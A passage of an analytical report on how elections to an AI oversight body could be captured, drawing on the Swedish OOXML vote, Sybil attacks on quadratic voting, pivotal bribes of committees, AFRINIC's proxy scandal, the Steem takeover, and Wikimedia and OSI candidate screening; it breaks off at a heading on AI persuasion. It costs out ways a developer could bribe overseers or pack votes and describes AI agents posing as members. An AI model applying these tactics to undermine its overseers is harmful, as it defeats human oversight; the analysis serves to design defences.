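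The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reported that the group voted for the format by 25 to 6, with three abstentions. The institute's rules let 23 new members join at the last minute. A small company paid about 17,000 kronor to join and take part, and at that rate the 23 would have paid about $52,000 in total.

Microsoft admitted encouraging its business partners to take part. In *Open XML*, its account of the vote, the company blames one employee for an email that offered two partners marketing help and extra support, and says the employee withdrew the offer within hours. It also accuses IBM of urging companies to join and vote no. An institute spokeswoman confirmed that both sides had recruited late, but the result suggests that most of the newcomers were on Microsoft's side.

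The institute soon declared the vote invalid on procedural grounds, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). It had no time to hold another before the international deadline, so Sweden abstained. Microsoft lost its yes vote but avoided the no vote many had expected. An AI developer could similarly benefit if a packed vote delayed a decision to block its model, even if a court later annulled the result.

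### Sybil attacks and quadratic voting

Recruits can change their minds or talk to journalists. A Sybil attack avoids this risk because one person controls all the extra votes. Attempts to make token voting fairer, such as quadratic voting, can make these attacks much more effective.

Quadratic voting gives each voter a number of votes equal to the square root of the tokens they commit. Committing 10,000 tokens buys 100 votes and committing 100 tokens buys 10, so a hundredfold advantage in tokens becomes a tenfold advantage in votes. The rule is meant to let people show how strongly they feel without letting the rich dominate.

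Giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens depends on each person having only one account. On most blockchains, anyone can open any number of accounts, called wallets. A person with 100 tokens in one wallet has 10 votes, but can get 100 votes by putting one token in each of 100 wallets. In general, splitting w tokens equally among n wallets gives n√(w/n) = √(nw) votes, which is √n times as many as one wallet would have.

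Supporters of quadratic voting hoped that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that such fees cannot restore the intended limit on wealth. Suppose an attacker has a tokens and each wallet costs c tokens in fees. With n wallets, the attacker has n√(a/n − c) votes. The best strategy is to put exactly c tokens in each wallet, which gives

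a / (2√c) votes.

With 200 tokens and a fee of one token, the attacker can fill 100 wallets and cast 100 votes. A fee of four tokens cuts this to 50 votes, but an attacker with 400 tokens can still cast 100. Votes still rise in direct proportion to wealth, as they do when each token carries one vote.

The proof also covers other rules based only on wallet size. If a wallet holding m tokens gets any votes, an attacker can keep creating wallets of that size, so twice the money buys about twice the votes. Minimum balances and waiting periods don't change this, because an attacker can fill the wallets months in advance. Refundable deposits only tie up the attacker's money for a while.

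Bennett and colleagues estimated the effect using the ten most recent completed votes at each of five DAOs. With one vote per token, matching all the votes cast at Uniswap would cost about $303 million on average. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who split tokens among many wallets could do it for about $75,000, roughly 4,000 times less. The same $75,000 in a single wallet would provide 1/259 of the votes needed. The calculation assumes that honest voters keep their usual wallets and don't turn out in greater numbers to resist, but a moderate rise in turnout would not close so large a gap.

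One vote per member has the same weakness if an oversight body does not check who its members are. The example body's dues then work like the minimum balance a wallet needs to vote, and one person could cast 1,800 votes by paying the same $36,000 in dues that 1,800 separate members would pay.

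## How can votes be bought or pooled?

A developer that cannot add its own voters to the example body could try to gain control of existing members' votes. At 6% turnout, the incumbent overseers would lose their seats if 901 of their supporters switched sides. If each switched for $20, the votes would cost $18,020, about half the price of packing the membership.

Members can pool their votes legitimately. Those who share an aim may form a coalition and back the same candidates, as both sides did in the Sierra Club's 2004 election. Those without time to study the candidates may delegate their votes by signing a proxy or naming a representative they trust. Collusion, by contrast, is trading votes for a private gain, such as money or a job, that is unrelated to how well the body does its work.

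All three produce a set of votes cast together, so they can look identical in the results. One test is whether the voters would have voted the same way without the reward. The test misses some cases, such as a developer paying for the campaign of a coalition that sincerely agrees with the developer.

### Bribing nine overseers for $90

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that bribing a committee, even one of nine people, can cost almost nothing if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

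Suppose the example body's nine overseers vote on whether to approve a developer's model, and five votes are enough. Each overseer thinks approval would be a serious mistake and would need $100,000 to compensate for it. The developer offers each of them $10 for a yes vote, plus $100,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows what one overseer gains or loses.

| Yes votes among the other eight | If the overseer votes no | If the overseer votes yes |
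|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | $0 | $10 |
| Exactly 4 | $0 | $10, after a $100,000 loss and a $100,010 payment |
| 5 to 8 | −$100,000 | −$99,990 |

Voting yes leaves the overseer $10 better off in every row, so all nine vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the developer pays $90 for a decision that costs the overseers $900,000 in total. If one overseer had decided alone, the developer would have had to pay more than $100,000.

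These offers are called pivotal bribes. They work because each overseer controls only one vote and cannot stop the others from approving the model. The developer could even make the offer to only six of the nine overseers. With six yes votes, no single one is decisive, so the model would pass six to three for $60, and the split would look like honest disagreement.

#### What the briber needs

The result depends on several assumptions, which an earlier version of *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) sets out and then relaxes. The most important is that the briber can see how everyone voted, since otherwise it cannot tell whose vote was decisive. The overseers must also care only about the outcome and the money, not about how they vote. An overseer who would feel ashamed to vote for a dangerous model would demand more than $10.

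The scheme also works only if the overseers believe the developer would pay. If exactly five voted yes, all five votes would be decisive and the developer would owe $500,050, though it never expects to pay this. An AI company could easily afford the sum, but the overseers could not sue for it.

Finally, the bribery works only if the overseers can't make binding agreements with one another. A promise to vote "no" doesn't help, because each overseer would still gain $10 by breaking it. A coalition that can punish members who break ranks, as a political party can, makes bribery more expensive. Some coalitions may therefore protect an oversight body from collusion.

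*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* considers a harder case for the briber, in which bribed members coordinate on the result they like best. The briber can still save money by bribing more than a bare majority, because each member's vote is then less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller bribe.

#### When secret votes help

If the overseers vote in secret, the developer can no longer pay for decisive votes. It can still promise to pay overseers if the model is approved, but it then has to compensate five of them in full, which raises the price from $90 to slightly more than $500,000. That is still far less than the $90 million that an early release was worth to the developer in the earlier example.

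Secret voting would prevent the example body's members from knowing which overseers to remove. Suppose instead that votes were public, and that voting yes would do $20,000 of damage to an overseer's reputation, whatever the result. The developer would have to compensate at least six overseers for that damage, or about $120,000 in total. Public votes would then give some protection, though less than secret ones.

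Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless voters put strong and well-informed pressure on each representative. When they do, public votes also let voters keep honest representatives and replace corrupt ones. AI oversight may not meet this condition, because few members can judge a technical decision. There is a good case for publishing the overseers' votes after a delay, but a briber willing to wait could also use those records to check how overseers voted.

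Another defence is to require unanimity, which makes every overseer decisive and raises the price to $900,000. But one overcautious overseer could then block every model. Dal Bó also considers letting the committee switch to unanimity by a secret vote after the developer has offered the bribes. If any one overseer could force the switch, the developer would again have to compensate all nine. If the switch needed five votes, the developer would have to compensate only five overseers, and if it needed all nine, only one.

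### Why a ballot should leave no proof

The case for secrecy is much stronger when thousands of members elect the overseers. Ordinary members represent only themselves, so nobody needs to know how they voted. A buyer also doesn't need pivotal bribes, because members already know their votes are unlikely to be decisive and so may sell them cheaply.

The secret ballot makes buying votes risky, because a member can take the developer's $20 and still vote for the incumbents without the developer finding out. This protection disappears if members can prove how they voted. For example, if the voting system emails each member a confirmation saying "You voted for Adams", members who sell their votes can show it to the buyer. The system must therefore prevent members from proving how they voted, even when they want to.

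This conflicts with another safeguard, a vote record that the public can check. If the example body published every member's vote, anyone could recount them, which would make it hard for captured overseers to falsify the result. But the developer could also look up each vote it had bought. If the body published only the totals, buyers would learn little, but members would have to trust whoever counted the votes.

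Publishing who voted, but not how, is a partial solution because members could discover that an impostor had voted in their name. Cryptographers have also designed systems that let voters check that their ballot was counted without being able to prove to anyone else how they voted. Few members could verify the mathematics, so most would still have to trust experts.

Votes can be bought even under a well-designed secret ballot. A buyer can watch someone vote at home or pay for their login details. Watching is less effective if members can replace an earlier vote, because they can vote again once the buyer has gone. A buyer can also pay people not to vote and check the list of participants afterwards, which would be especially effective if a recall needed a quorum.

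### Borrowed votes on blockchains

Many DAOs have no secret ballot. The blockchain permanently records each vote, so a buyer can check how someone voted, and a program can handle the payment without either side having to trust the other.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes services that lend out the votes attached to tokens without lending the tokens themselves. Token holders put their tokens into a pool and earn a fee when somebody borrows the votes. The borrower never owns the tokens, so they lose nothing if the price falls. The survey found that one such pool, Paladin Lending, held too few tokens for an attacker to win a vote using that pool alone.

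People can also gain votes by borrowing tokens. In 2022 somebody apparently borrowed a large number of MakerDAO's tokens to sway a vote, then returned them unused after other members noticed. Public records let members spot such borrowing and respond. Researchers have built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would hide vote buying from other members, but Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in active use in 2024.

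Delegation can also make votes cheaper to buy. A few delegates often control a large share of a DAO's votes while owning few tokens, so they lose little money if a decision harms the DAO. Most delegates are publicly known, however, and could lose their reputation or face prosecution for taking a bribe. An oversight body with one vote per member would have the same problem if a few people collected most of the proxies.

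### How AFRINIC's election collapsed

The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), based in Mauritius, distributes internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region. It resembles an oversight body in that its members elect the board that enforces rules against them. In 2025 some people arrived at its board election claiming to hold hundreds of other members' votes.

#### A registry without a board

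Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company run by the address broker Lu Heng, received about 6.3 million IP addresses from AFRINIC in four blocks, starting in 2013. AFRINIC tried to reclaim them in 2021, but the company obtained a court order to stop it, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* (2026). The dispute was about using African addresses in other regions. Cloud Innovation maintains that it acquired the addresses legitimately.

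One AFRINIC member disabled its overseers without winning a vote. Its lawsuits froze AFRINIC's bank account and prevented elections, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that has also criticised AFRINIC's defenders. AFRINIC had no functioning board from 2022, and a court-appointed receiver eventually took charge.

The receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, organised an election for June 2025. ICANN objected to the nominating committee and went to court, as did a Tanzanian association of internet providers. On 19 June the Supreme Court of Mauritius dismissed both challenges, finding that ICANN had no standing. The Internet Governance Project called ICANN's intervention an overreach.

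#### The limit that nobody applied

AFRINIC's bylaws limit each voting member to five proxies in an election and forbid candidates from acting as proxies. But in the June election people could also vote using powers of attorney, which are broader legal authorisations to act for someone else, and there was no limit on how many one person could use. ICANN's chief executive, Lindqvist (2025), wrote to the receiver in *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election* that this was a departure from AFRINIC's earlier practice.

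In-person voting took place on 23 June. According to *AFRINIC slammed for controversial board election* (Moyo, 2025), South Africa's Internet Service Providers' Association (ISPA) reported that people had arrived with more than 800 purported powers of attorney, although AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 members. One member's representative tried to vote and learned that somebody had already voted on the member's behalf, using a power of attorney the member said it had never given.

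The nominating committee suspended voting that afternoon, and the receiver annulled the election two days later. ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) later gave a higher estimate, describing one unnamed party that claimed to represent nearly half of all members. ISPA was one of the complainants, and its two figures don't match.

The extent of the fraud is also unclear. The receiver annulled the vote while police were still investigating, and said in a statement from AFRINIC (2025) that he could not yet report the extent of the irregularities. He had found one forged power of attorney. Lindqvist replied in a second letter that several members had reported others, and called the forgery a symptom of a compromised process rather than its cause.

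The criticism is sound, because the election would have been easy to capture even if every document had been genuine. Under the five-proxy limit, someone with 800 authorisations would have needed at least 160 people to carry them. That many people would have been hard to find, and any of them could have exposed the plan. Without the limit, one person could have carried all 800. The bylaw was useful, but the organisers made it ineffective by accepting a different document that served the same purpose as a proxy.

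Nobody has shown that anyone paid bribes to get these powers of attorney. The Internet Governance Project says that the Number Resource Society, Lu Heng's advocacy group, had campaigned to sway and "sometimes buy" votes at AFRINIC and its Asia-Pacific counterpart, but it wrote that before the documents were discovered. Some members may have delegated their votes willingly, and others apparently never delegated them.

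#### The September rerun

Dabee (2025), in *Notice to AFRINIC Members and the Internet Community*, banned proxies and powers of attorney for the next election and moved all voting online. Each member had to designate a voter. AFRINIC planned to notify the member's registered contacts so that they could object, and to publish the full list of voters. A court also ordered the Electoral Commissioner of Mauritius to supervise the election.

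Voting ran from 10 to 12 September 2025. Of 581 registered members, 548 completed a biometric identity check and 484 voted, according to allAfrica's *Un nouveau conseil d'administration élu sous la supervision de la Commission électorale*. They filled eight seats, one of which was uncontested. The 800 powers of attorney from June would have been enough to outvote all 484 of them.

Only about a fifth of the membership voted, so stricter checks may have kept some honest members away. The checks also did not prevent open coalitions, nor should they have. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had endorsed seven of the eight winners, according to Briefly's *AFRINIC has elected a board. Now the hard work begins*. Its influence worries some observers, but members could know about its endorsements before they voted, unlike a hidden stock of authorisations.

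AFRINIC was able to function again by November 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025). The new board has since appointed Mike Silber as chief executive, starting in January 2027. It made the appointment "with the consent of the Receiver", according to NRO's *AFRINIC Appoints Mike Silber as Chief Executive Officer*, so the elected directors have not fully regained control.

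After the failed election, Cloud Innovation asked a court to dissolve AFRINIC, and the case is still open. The court allowed ICANN to join it in May 2026, according to CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* (2026). A judge who spoke anonymously to CircleID expected the petition to return in February 2027, but no published order seems to set that date.

AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation even disagree about what kind of member Cloud Innovation is. In October 2026 its name appeared on Mauritius's official register of AFRINIC's members, a status that can bring greater legal powers than holding addresses. The receiver demanded the name's removal (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). The two sides rely on different court pronouncements from June 2025.

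A large AI developer could use similar lawsuits to stop an oversight body from holding elections or paying its staff. AFRINIC's experience is an imperfect guide, because its members are organisations competing for scarce IP addresses, and some had millions of dollars' worth at stake. Individual members of an AI oversight body would have less reason to fight over its elections, and might be less likely to notice if somebody voted in their name.

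### The Steem takeover

Steem was a blockchain network with its own social media site. Its token holders elected 20 main "witnesses", who recorded transactions and decided whether to accept changes to the software. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival network Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind the site. The purchase included a large holding of tokens that Steemit had promised not to vote with. The witnesses feared that Sun would vote with these tokens anyway, so they changed the software to freeze them.

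In March three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted with tokens that their customers had deposited. Their votes helped replace all 20 witnesses with operators favourable to Sun, and these new witnesses removed the freeze. Each account could give its full voting weight to each of up to 30 witnesses, so the largest bloc could fill every place.

The customers had left their tokens with the exchanges to store or trade, not to elect anyone. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after an outcry, and Binance's chief executive said the company had thought it was supporting a routine upgrade. An institution that holds voting rights for thousands of people can therefore decide an election without meaning to. Sun's side also had a fair complaint, because the old witnesses had frozen the votes of someone who could have removed them.

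Later that month, opponents of the takeover launched Hive, a copy of the network with the same accounts and balances, except for Steemit's holding. Many users and developers moved to Hive, while Sun's side kept control of the original network.

#### Could members of an AI oversight body leave?

Steem's users could leave because the most valuable parts of the network were its software and records, which were public, and its community, which they could bring with them. Members of an AI oversight body could likewise start a new organisation with the same rules and perhaps hire some of the old staff. But they could not copy a legal power to block models or a contract that gave evaluators access to a developer's systems, and a developer that had captured the old body would have every reason to stay with it.

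Leaving the body would work better if its influence came from its reputation. If insurers, customers and governments relied on its safety ratings by choice, they could switch to a rival founded by the departing members. The rival would still need access to the models. A developer could refuse, but customers might take the refusal as a warning.

A body with an official monopoly is much harder to leave. AFRINIC's members cannot simply set up a second registry, because two registries might assign the same address to different networks. Similarly, two AI regulators could not both have the final say on whether a company may release a model.

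When members cannot take something valuable with them, they may threaten to destroy it. In November 2023 an attacker bought enough tokens to seize the remaining funds of Indexed Finance, a DAO. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, its members had already begun voting on a proposal to make the funds inaccessible to everyone. The attacker had bought the tokens too late to win that vote, and accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. Members of an AI oversight body could rarely make such a threat, since only a legislature or court could cancel the body's legal powers.

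Leaving may even help the people who captured the body. If half of the 2,400 members who voted against the bloc in the earlier example left in protest, the bloc would need just over 600 votes at the next election instead of 1,800. The members who left would still be affected by any models the captured body approved.

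## Who decides which candidates may stand and whether the result counts?

A developer doesn't need to buy votes or recruit members if its allies decide who may stand. Suppose a committee of three screens candidates for the example body, and 70% of the body's members want a stricter overseer. If two of the three reject every strict candidate, the members can choose only among lenient ones, however many vote. Winning over those two committee members could help the developer as much as finding 1,800 extra voters.

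Sitting overseers may have other ways to control an election. They can schedule the vote to close before a damaging report comes out, or change the rules once they know who is running. If the election is only advisory, they can ignore the result and appoint someone other than the winner.

The Wikimedia Foundation and the Open Source Initiative used powers of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Neither supervises a powerful company, and nobody has shown that an outside interest had captured either board. But a captured board could have taken the same steps and given the same reasons.

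### The Wikimedia Foundation's 2025 election

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, has a board of 12 trustees. The board appoints five, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales holds one seat, and volunteers and affiliated groups choose the other six. Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) explain in *The election that isn't* that the volunteers' vote is formally only a recommendation. The bylaws required a community vote until December 2020, when the board replaced this requirement with a vaguer "nomination process". A volunteer committee runs the elections, but the foundation gives the board authority over every part of them.

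Seventeen people applied for two seats in 2025. Twelve were eligible, and the affiliates shortlisted six of them. Voting was due to start on 27 August, with background checks afterwards. On 21 August the board's Governance Committee and the Elections Committee postponed the vote to 8 October, so that the foundation could check and interview all six candidates first.

On 1 October the board adopted a new policy for reviewing candidates. The criteria included whether a candidate would create "reputational, financial, operational, or other types of risk". Two days later the board announced a ballot of only four names. It had removed Ravan al-Taie and Lane Rasberry, and had already decided not to replace removed candidates with applicants the affiliates had passed over.

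The board listed general criteria, such as judgement and discretion, but did not say publicly why either candidate had failed. In August *The Jerusalem Post* had criticised al-Taie's social media posts about the war in Gaza. A statement in her defence said the article's poor translation had distorted her words. One trustee, Victoria Doronina, then gave her own reasons in an email that a colleague called unofficial. She thought such posts endangered the foundation's reputation, and that Rasberry wanted to disclose non-public information. Rasberry told Soni (2025) in *The BoT bump* that openness meant making public information accessible, not publishing private information.

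More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia groups signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many promised to boycott the vote. Turnout still appeared comparable to previous years, according to The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025). The Wikimedia Foundation (2024) had counted close to 6,000 voters a year earlier, so 200 people staying away would have reduced turnout by only about 3%. Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński won the two seats (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025, *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*). The boycott was a weak form of protest because it removed critics' votes without obliging the board to do anything.

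#### The board's reasons

The board had a good argument for checking candidates before the vote. Two trustees, Maciej Nadzikiewicz and Lorenzo Losa, told Soni that the board didn't want people to vote for someone it could not seat. No winner had failed the checks before, but overruling voters after an election would probably have caused even more anger. The decision was also unanimous, and the community had filled half the board's seats, so the trustees whom the board had appointed did not make it alone.

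In its public message, the board added that difficult times called for a "strongly unified board" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025). Critics took this to mean that the board was screening out dissent. Nadzikiewicz and Losa denied this and said the board had always included critics of the foundation.

The policy's timing is harder to defend, because the board adopted it after learning the candidates' names. Nobody outside the board could tell whether it had set a general standard or written one with two people in mind. Wikimedia Deutschland, the movement's second-largest organisation, suggested vetting candidates before the affiliates drew up their shortlist, so that the affiliates could fill all six places on it with people the board was willing to seat.

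The board gave the candidates' privacy as one reason for its silence. Privacy is a good reason to withhold what a candidate wants kept secret, but Rasberry had publicly agreed to any disclosure. He later told Soni that the foundation had asked him not to publish the reasons it gave him.

#### Stricter rules for future candidates

On 17 July 2026 the board proposed new eligibility criteria for candidates. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them in full. Candidates would need fluent English, an account at least four years old, and two years' experience within the past six in at least one position on a list. The list includes senior volunteer posts on Wikipedia, seats on certain Wikimedia committees, and seats on the board of an outside organisation at least a tenth of the foundation's size. An editor who had held no position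 on the list would not be able to stand. According to a reader's comment under the article, the board expected to refine the proposal.

Anyone can check whether a candidate has held a listed post, so these criteria would leave the board less discretion than a judgement about temperament would. But they would also make the listed posts more valuable. The list includes advisers to the board's committees, so if the board picks those advisers, it can help decide who qualifies. Another reader had already promised to support almost any suitable administrator for one of the listed volunteer posts, to widen the pool of future candidates. A developer's allies could use the same tactic in an AI oversight body, although the two-year requirement would force them to plan well ahead.

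### The Open Source Initiative's elections

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is an American nonprofit that maintains definitions of open-source software and, more recently, open-source AI. In 2025 its affiliated organisations and individual supporters voted on board seats. Two candidates, Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, wanted to repeal the AI definition. According to the software news site LWN, they also objected to a clause in the board agreement that requires directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", especially those that were not unanimous. OSI had already refused another would-be candidate in a dispute over whether the nomination deadline should follow California time.

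Voting closed on 17 March. An hour later OSI emailed the candidates and demanded that they sign the agreement within 47 hours, before it released the results. Kuhn (2025) recalls in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that OSI had earlier told candidates they need not sign until the board appointed them. Kuhn and Fontana returned signed copies with their own proposed changes, and a third candidate missed the email, according to an account quoted by FOSS Force (2025).

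The Open Source Initiative (OSI) left three candidates out of the final tally in its board election. OSI's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) explains that two had not signed the current agreement and one had returned it late. A petition then called for the full results.

OSI excluded candidates before it announced a result, so voters could not tell whether they had elected someone it rejected. An organisation may reasonably ask its directors to accept common rules, and Kuhn and Fontana knew about the clause because they had campaigned against it. But OSI could have waited to see who had won. If a winner had then refused to sign, the board would have had to overrule the voters openly.

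The clause itself would be dangerous in an AI oversight body because an overseer who thought colleagues had approved an unsafe model would have to defend the approval in public or break the agreement.

#### Why OSI paused its 2026 election

In January 2026 the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) decided not to hold that spring's election. OSI's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) states that OSI is not a membership organisation and that filling the seats had always been the board's responsibility. It adds that the board had generally followed the voters' recommendations, but calls the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable". A working group was to recommend a better process by September, and it published an update, OSI's *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026), on 2 December.

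The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had contributed to the confusion about who held the power. Its archived page *OSI Board of Directors* describes the board as "member-elected" and then explains that the election results are advisory.

The worry about manipulation is more convincing, because so few people voted. Affiliates cast 48 ballots in 2025, one of them empty, according to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*. OSI used the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and a candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat. With 47 valid ballots and two seats, the usual quota is 16, so a company that controlled the votes of 16 affiliates could have guaranteed itself a director. Individuals also cast few ballots, 158 in 2024, according to a forum post in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI's board of directors in 2025*.

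Without elections, however, an even smaller group chooses the directors. Readers of LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) disagreed about whether OSI had a practical alternative. One thought OSI's elections were unusual for an American charity. Others pointed to Software in the Public Interest, a similar nonprofit whose members elect the board.

An advisory election counts as L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, even if the board has always followed the results. It could reach L2 if the board could reject a winner only for reasons and by a procedure it had published before nominations opened. The board could still reject someone who failed a background check, but it could not invent a reason after seeing who had won.

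### Would an independent screening panel be fairer?

Boards have serious reasons for wanting the last word on new members. Directors, unlike voters, bear ultimate responsibility for an organisation's finances and legal affairs, according to a reply on the Open Source Initiative's forum. Background checks can also uncover facts that voters would struggle to find, such as a fraud conviction. In AI oversight, a check might reveal that a developer was secretly paying a candidate who campaigned as its critic.

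These are arguments for screening candidates, but not for letting incumbents do it. James Heilman, whom the Wikimedia board removed as a trustee about ten years earlier, suggested that an independent group of elected volunteers oversee decisions on who could stand. The volunteers would sign non-disclosure agreements and receive information from the foundation's legal and safety staff.

This would meet much of both sides' concern, because the panel could consider confidential evidence and incumbents could no longer exclude their critics. But the panel would rely on staff for information, so staff loyal to captured overseers could exaggerate a minor complaint against a critic or leave out a developer's payments to an ally. Candidates would need to see the allegations against them, and the panel would need money for its own enquiries.

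The board would also remain legally responsible for decisions it made with a member it considered unfit. This objection is weaker, because elected boards often include members their colleagues would not have chosen, and one bad overseer out of nine can usually do only limited damage.

#### Choosing the panel

If the sitting overseers appointed the panel, they would regain most of the power they had given up. If members elected it, turnout might be even lower than in the main election, and a bloc could capture the panel first and use it to control later ballots. An outside authority could appoint it, but people may distrust that choice too, as the dispute over AFRINIC's nominating committee showed.

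A lottery, like the one that fills the IETF's nominating committee, is harder to rig. Suppose the example body draws seven panel members from a large pool in which 20% secretly support a developer. Any supporters drawn might use the panel to exclude an honest critic or to keep a planted candidate whom everyone else wants to exclude.

| Votes needed to exclude a candidate | Chance that the developer's supporters can exclude a critic by themselves | Chance that they can save a planted candidate |
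|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 15% |

The higher threshold is probably better, although it makes planted candidates harder to stop. Members can still vote against a planted candidate, especially if the panel publishes its concerns, but they cannot vote for a critic who isn't on the ballot.

### How a security or conflict check can become a veto

An AI oversight body would need stricter checks than Wikimedia or OSI because its overseers might read about unpatched security flaws or see how a model could help somebody build a weapon. Some of that material could be classified, so a government agency would have to grant them security clearance first.

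If candidates needed security clearance to stand, the agency that grants it could veto them. It could refuse a critic on secret evidence that neither the candidate nor the voters could challenge. This would be especially worrying if the government wanted lenient oversight.

The agency that grants security clearances might be able to keep candidates out without refusing anyone. If nominations close after 60 days and clearance takes 90, only people who already hold a clearance can stand, and many of them will have worked for the government or its contractors. Letting candidates stand while they wait would remove this obstacle. A winner who still lacked clearance could vote on unclassified matters while cleared colleagues handled the rest. But captured overseers with clearance could then try to shut that person out of the most important safety decisions by including classified material in them.

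Conflict-of-interest rules can have a similar effect, because the definition of a conflict determines who may stand. Suppose 20 people want to stand. Eight have worked for AI developers, six for groups that campaign for stricter rules, and six for neither.

| Who may not stand | Former developer staff left | Former campaigners left | Others left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody barred | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Former developer staff | 0 | 6 | 6 |
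| Former campaigners | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Both groups | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A ban on campaigners would leave 14 candidates, 8 of them former developer staff, though captured overseers could present it as a way to keep the body neutral. Barring both groups would treat them equally but exclude many of the people who know most about AI.

Some conflicts of interest can be resolved after the election. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) required new trustees to resign from certain other Wikimedia roles within two weeks of appointment, and Rasberry had offered to leave *The Signpost*, the volunteer newspaper he worked on. An AI overseer could similarly sell shares or give up a consulting contract after winning. A promise of a future job at a developer is harder to resolve, because there may be nothing to sell or resign from and no record for a background check to find.

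## How does AI change the risk?

AI could give a developer new ways to influence an election through the voters, whom background checks on candidates don't cover. An AI system can pose as a member of the oversight body, persuade a real member, or vote on a member's behalf. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments. The evidence on fake members and AI voters comes mainly from blockchain networks, and no study seems to have tested any of the three methods in an election for an AI oversight body.

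### AI systems that pose as members

Fake accounts were already cheap before AI, but it was hard to make them behave like different people. Someone running 1,800 fake members by hand would struggle to give each one a consistent history and a distinct writing style, and to answer other members' questions. A language model can do this for every account. *Personhood credentials* (2024) identifies two trends that make such deception easier: AI is becoming harder to distinguish from people online, and it is becoming cheaper and more widely available.

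The ten-hour work requirement considered earlier made packing the example body expensive mainly because the attacker had to pay recruits for their time. If members can do the work online and nobody checks who they are, AI agents could do it instead. The attacker would then pay $18,000 for 900 memberships, plus the cost of running the models. That could be less than the $36,000 needed with no work requirement, because the ten hours would still drive away half of the honest voters, leaving fewer to outvote.

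Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms" of AI agents that coordinate with one another, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Their article does not measure how common swarms are. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) counts agents as a swarm only if they keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to the responses they get and act with some autonomy, which excludes AI personas that people largely direct. The components of such swarms already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

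An attacker could win a board election without a fully autonomous swarm, because a few people directing 1,800 AI personas would get just as many votes.

### Proving that a voter is a person

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each human exactly one credential, so that extra accounts bring no extra votes. They may rely on official identity documents, people vouching for one another, or body scans. *Personhood credentials* proposes a credential that people would store on their own devices. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show that the holder is a person without revealing anything else. An election would also need a way to detect reused credentials.

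#### Rented identities on Idena

According to *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, kept out bots but still failed to give each person an independent vote. Every one to three weeks, Idena's users logged on at the same time and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Few people could solve two sets at once, so few could keep more than one account. Bots did not manage to create fake accounts during the period studied, which ended in May 2022, but today's AI models would probably do much better.

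Idena users could earn $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work in each round. People whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers began paying others to pass the test and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled about 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Ohlhaver's co-authors Nikulin and Berman both hold Idena tokens, and Nikulin is a founder of Idena, which makes their unflattering report more credible.

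Idena had made it risky to buy an account outright. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and a seller who had kept a copy of the keys could cancel the account after the sale by withdrawing that money. Renting was safer for the puppeteer because the real person kept coming back to take the test and had a reason to keep the account open.

If a developer paid 1,800 verified people $14 each for one election, it would spend $25,200 on top of their dues. That is trivial when each vote is worth $50,000 to the developer. Proof of personhood would still help, because the developer would have to recruit 1,800 real people instead of creating fake members, and any of those people could go to a journalist.

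#### Privacy and control of the issuer

World, the best-known scheme based on body scans, photographs people's irises. It had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, according to an unaudited company figure reported by the trade site Proof of Talk. European regulators have acted against it over its handling of biometric data. A leak would be especially serious because irises, unlike passwords, can't be changed. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that World tries to reduce this danger by storing a code derived from the iris instead of the scan, unless the user chooses otherwise.

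Whoever issues proof-of-personhood credentials could refuse them to real people or create them for invented ones. An oversight body that relied on World for these credentials would let a company linked to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, decide who could vote on OpenAI's overseers. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* calls proof of personhood "constitutional infrastructure" because it shapes who can act and speak online.

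A credential showing that a voter is a real person also doesn't prove that the person decided how to vote. In March 2026, World launched a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). A vote cast by such an agent would have a real person behind it, but that person might not know who the candidates were.

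### How well AI persuades people

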